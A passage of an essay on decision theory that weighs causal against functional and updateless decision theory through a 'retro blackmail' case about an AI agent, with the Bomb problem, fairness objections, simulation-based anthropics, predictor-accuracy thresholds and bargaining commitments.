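Those programmers were in a better position, because what they wrote would affect what the researcher later read. Under CDT, they should therefore build an agent that refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein make this point about counterfactual blackmail, and it applies equally to retro blackmail. So a supporter of CDT can accept their advice about designing AI and still reject their verdict on CDT. But this agreement would end if the researcher had studied the programmers before they wrote any code and predicted what they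 would write. Programmers who followed CDT would then treat his prediction as settled and build an agent that pays, for the same reason that the agent leaves itself unpatched.

Another way to reconcile the two sides is to treat their disagreement as lying outside decision theory. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating these cases as something like cooperation with one's past self. That works for counterfactual blackmail, where the agent would earlier have wanted to bind itself to refuse, but not for retro blackmail, where a CDT agent has no past self that wanted it to refuse.

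### The Bomb case

Garfinkel thought that UDT had a worse problem than CDT because it violates a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse": it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse. UDT refuses to pay once the virus is out, even though refusing at that point definitely makes things worse.

MacAskill defends a similar principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a person who is certain of their situation and of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. His example, Bomb, has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the person and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that they would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining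 that she predicted "right". The person is alone in the universe and nobody will ever predict them again. Under FDT, the person should take the left box, because if their algorithm returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than any of CDT's odd recommendations.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, replied that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem. People who would take the left box nearly always find it empty and save $100. At the stated error rate, taking the left box is the better policy for anyone who would pay less than $10²⁶ to avoid the fire. In Demski's view, a person who objects after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains about losing.

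A member of MIRI's staff argued that Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. She asks for $1 if you lose and pays you $2 if you win, but only if she predicts that you would pay her after losing. Once you have lost, you are certain that paying would leave you $1 poorer, so under the principle you should refuse. The predictor foresees this and never pays you, so you miss a bet worth 50 cents on average. Bensinger similarly objected to Garfinkel's principle that a general policy of not making things worse makes things worse. Garfinkel replied that this was again a point about procedures. He admitted that he had little more than intuition for giving his principle more weight, and that there might be no correct criterion.

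The Bomb thought experiment is an objection to choosing a policy without updating on what one sees, but the retro blackmail argument against CDT doesn't require choosing that way. An agent that updates but uses logical counterfactuals takes the right-hand box in Bomb because it has read the note, and it still installs the patch against retro blackmail. One can therefore reject FDT because of Bomb and still think the CDT agent is wrong to leave itself unpatched.

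### Is the problem fair?

Another defence of CDT is that the set-up rewards agents for being a certain type, not for choosing well. The philosopher James Joyce argues this way about Newcomb's problem, in a passage that Arbital quotes. In his version, the closed box is a bank account and the clear box is a $1,000 bill. Rachel takes the bill and gets nothing more, while Irene refuses it and has $1,000,000 in her account. Rachel admits that she would like to be the refusing type, but she is wishing for Irene's options, "not sanctioning her choice". Rachel's account never held a million, so taking the $1,000 was the best she could do. The argument is informal, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises Joyce for giving no formal motivation for siding with CDT.

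The agent in retro blackmail can give a similar excuse. The researcher had read a program that pays, so the demand was always going to come, and paying cost less than refusing. However, Joyce's defence relies on Rachel being unable to change her type, whereas the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides anything. Anyone defending the agent has to say that the old program's type is the one that counts. Arbital objects that Rachel is powerless only because she believes she is, since her current reasoning settles her type. The objection is stronger in retro blackmail, where the researcher is predicting the reasoning that leads the agent to decide not to change.

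In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends paying the blackmailer. He considers a case where a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. People who refuse may seldom receive such threats, but you have already received one, and refusing can't change that. He accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

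Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among agents who face a blackmail demand, those who follow CDT lose less. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the demands they never receive, as an engineer would when deciding which kind of agent to build. Even then, FDT agents can do badly. Suppose someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but thinks their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children, this person would probably not exist. Someone who follows FDT will therefore have children and end up more miserable than a CDT agent would.

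Supporters of FDT reply that decision theories should be judged only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour alone. Arbital's example of an unfair problem is a villain who hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose, from which we would learn nothing about CDT. Retro blackmail is fair by this definition because the researcher leaves alone any agent whose original code leads it to refuse, whether the cause is UDT, stubbornness or a programmer who typed in the word "refuse". Schwarz answers that supporters of CDT don't have to accept this definition. They can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. He sees no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always wins.

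Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) traces the disagreement to a choice between two experiments on Newcomb's problem. The first varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. The second varies the decision theory that people use and lets the predictions follow, so people whose theory recommends taking one box end up richer. Greene prefers the second experiment, and points out that the predictor rewards people for being likely to take one box, not for being irrational.

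But Greene makes an exception for predictions made before the agent was born. The agent's theory can't have caused these predictions, so the experiment would be testing whatever produced the agent. Retro blackmail is close to such a case, because the prediction is based on a program that was finished before the agent made any choice. One could say that the problem tests the programmers. Soares and Fallenstein could accept that, since they were asking what programmers should build, but it weakens the charge that the agent chose irrationally.

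Programmers could also keep CDT and change what the agent wants. Schwarz suggests an agent too proud to give in to blackmail, since good predictors would not blackmail it. On Soares and Fallenstein's figures, the agent would have to value not giving in at more than $50 million, the difference between the two losses. The pride would also have to be in the original code, because a CDT agent without it would later have no more reason to install it than to install the patch.

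### Could the agent be the simulation?

If the researcher makes the prediction by running the original code, a CDT agent might wonder whether it is the copy on the researcher's computer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines this idea for Newcomb-like problems in general. In Newcomb's own problem, a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated should take one box. Doing so causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if the agent is real, for an average gain of $499,500.

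Their method also works on retro blackmail. Suppose an agent deciding whether to install the patch thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, cares about the real agent's money either way, and expects its counterpart to stay unpatched. If it is the simulation, installing the patch stops the researcher from releasing the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, the virus is coming anyway and the patch costs an extra $50 million. Installing the patch therefore gains $25 million on average, which gives the agent a purely causal reason to refuse the blackmail. The patch is worthwhile whenever the probability of being the simulation is above one-third. Soares and Fallenstein's argument that a CDT agent will never install the patch assumes that the agent knows it is not the simulation.

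The researcher may not need to run the agent's code, though. A good programmer could read it, find the part that compares the causal effects of paying and refusing, and conclude that the agent will pay. There would then be no simulated copy that the agent might be, so it would again have no causal reason to refuse. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar case in which Newcomb's predictor relies on the agent's genes, which play the same part as the original source code. Leaving simulations aside, a CDT agent in that case would see no point in committing itself to one box at any time after its birth.

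Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nobody simulates the agent. If something is sure to match the agent's behaviour, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy of itself. The reply would then also cover the case where the researcher only reads the agent's code. But the agent would have to believe that it might be a thought in the researcher's head, which is much stranger than suspecting that it is a program on the researcher's computer.

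They prove that suitable beliefs about which copy one is can make CDT accept the best advance policy, but only for cases where other people's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump, no reasonable rule for forming such beliefs works in every problem. A very cautious researcher could cause such a jump by releasing the virus when the agent's chance of paying is just above some level and dropping the plan when it is just below. The method may still work for retro blackmail with such a researcher, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

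Whether the researcher runs the code or reads it matters for FDT as well. A recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that FDT gives an answer only if the predictor runs an exact simulation, because there is no fact about how a different algorithm would behave if the agent's algorithm gave an output that it cannot give. It also argues that if two methods of prediction always agree, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. FDT violates this rule when one predictor simulates the agent and the other looks for a gene. The simulation defence of CDT violates it too, since the agent would refuse a researcher who ran its code but pay one who read it.

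### When refusing is the better policy

Refusing prevents blackmail only if blackmailers predict fairly well and act on their predictions. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor and don't calculate how much accuracy refusing requires, but the threshold follows from their payoffs. Paying costs two-thirds as much as the damage from the virus, so refusing is the better policy if refusers are threatened less than two-thirds as often as payers.

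If the researcher is right about both kinds of agent with probability *a*, payers receive the threat with probability *a* and refusers with probability 1 − *a*, so refusing is better when *a* is above 60%. If prediction is perfect but some blackmailers threaten everyone regardless, refusing is better as long as they make up less than two-thirds of the total. When both problems occur together, the limit is lower:

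| Accuracy of those who predict | Refusing is better if the share who threaten regardless is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 60% | Never better |

"Never pay" is therefore a poor rule for an agent whose blackmailers can't predict it or don't try to. If the agent can tell that a blackmailer would have made the threat anyway, FDT and CDT both recommend paying. But this doesn't justify CDT's answer in the original problem, where prediction is perfect and the researcher acts on it. An unpatched CDT agent that is sure it isn't a simulation pays at every accuracy in the table, including those where refusing would cost far less.

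### When both sides can commit

A blackmailer could take advantage of this by deliberately ignoring predictions. In Slepnev's number game, the human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it, and the agent ends up with $1 despite being the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction could harm an agent. A blackmailer could similarly release the virus without reading the agent's code, confident that the agent will foresee this and pay. An agent that treats the blackmailer's plan as fixed pays and loses $100 million. An agent that refuses anyway gives blackmailers less reason to try this, but loses $150 million each time one does.

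Arbital describes the same difficulty in bargaining. One player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The proposer wants to be known for never offering more than $1, and the responder for never accepting less than $9. If both commit to these policies, the responder rejects the offer and both get nothing.

Arbital illustrates threats by adding nuclear weapons to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player launches, both lose 100 points. The second player moves after seeing the first player's move. Suppose the first player uses CDT and can read the second player's code. If the second player is programmed to defect when the first cooperates and to launch otherwise, the first player cooperates and scores 0, while the second scores 3. But if both players use theories like FDT, either could try this strategy, and it isn't clear who should give way.

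One possibility is that such agents all ignore blackmail. This requires a definition of blackmail that nobody could get round by changing their own preferences and saying that they simply enjoy launching missiles. The other possibility is that they give in most of the time and launch just often enough to make threats unprofitable. In Arbital's example, the victim cooperates with probability 98.8% and launches with probability 1.2%. The blackmailer's expected payoff is then about 1.76, less than the 2 it would get if both cooperated. But if other victims are easier to exploit, this small penalty may not deter blackmailers.

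According to Arbital's draft, deriving either outcome from basic principles is an open problem. That problem does not arise in retro blackmail because the researcher has not committed to anything in advance.
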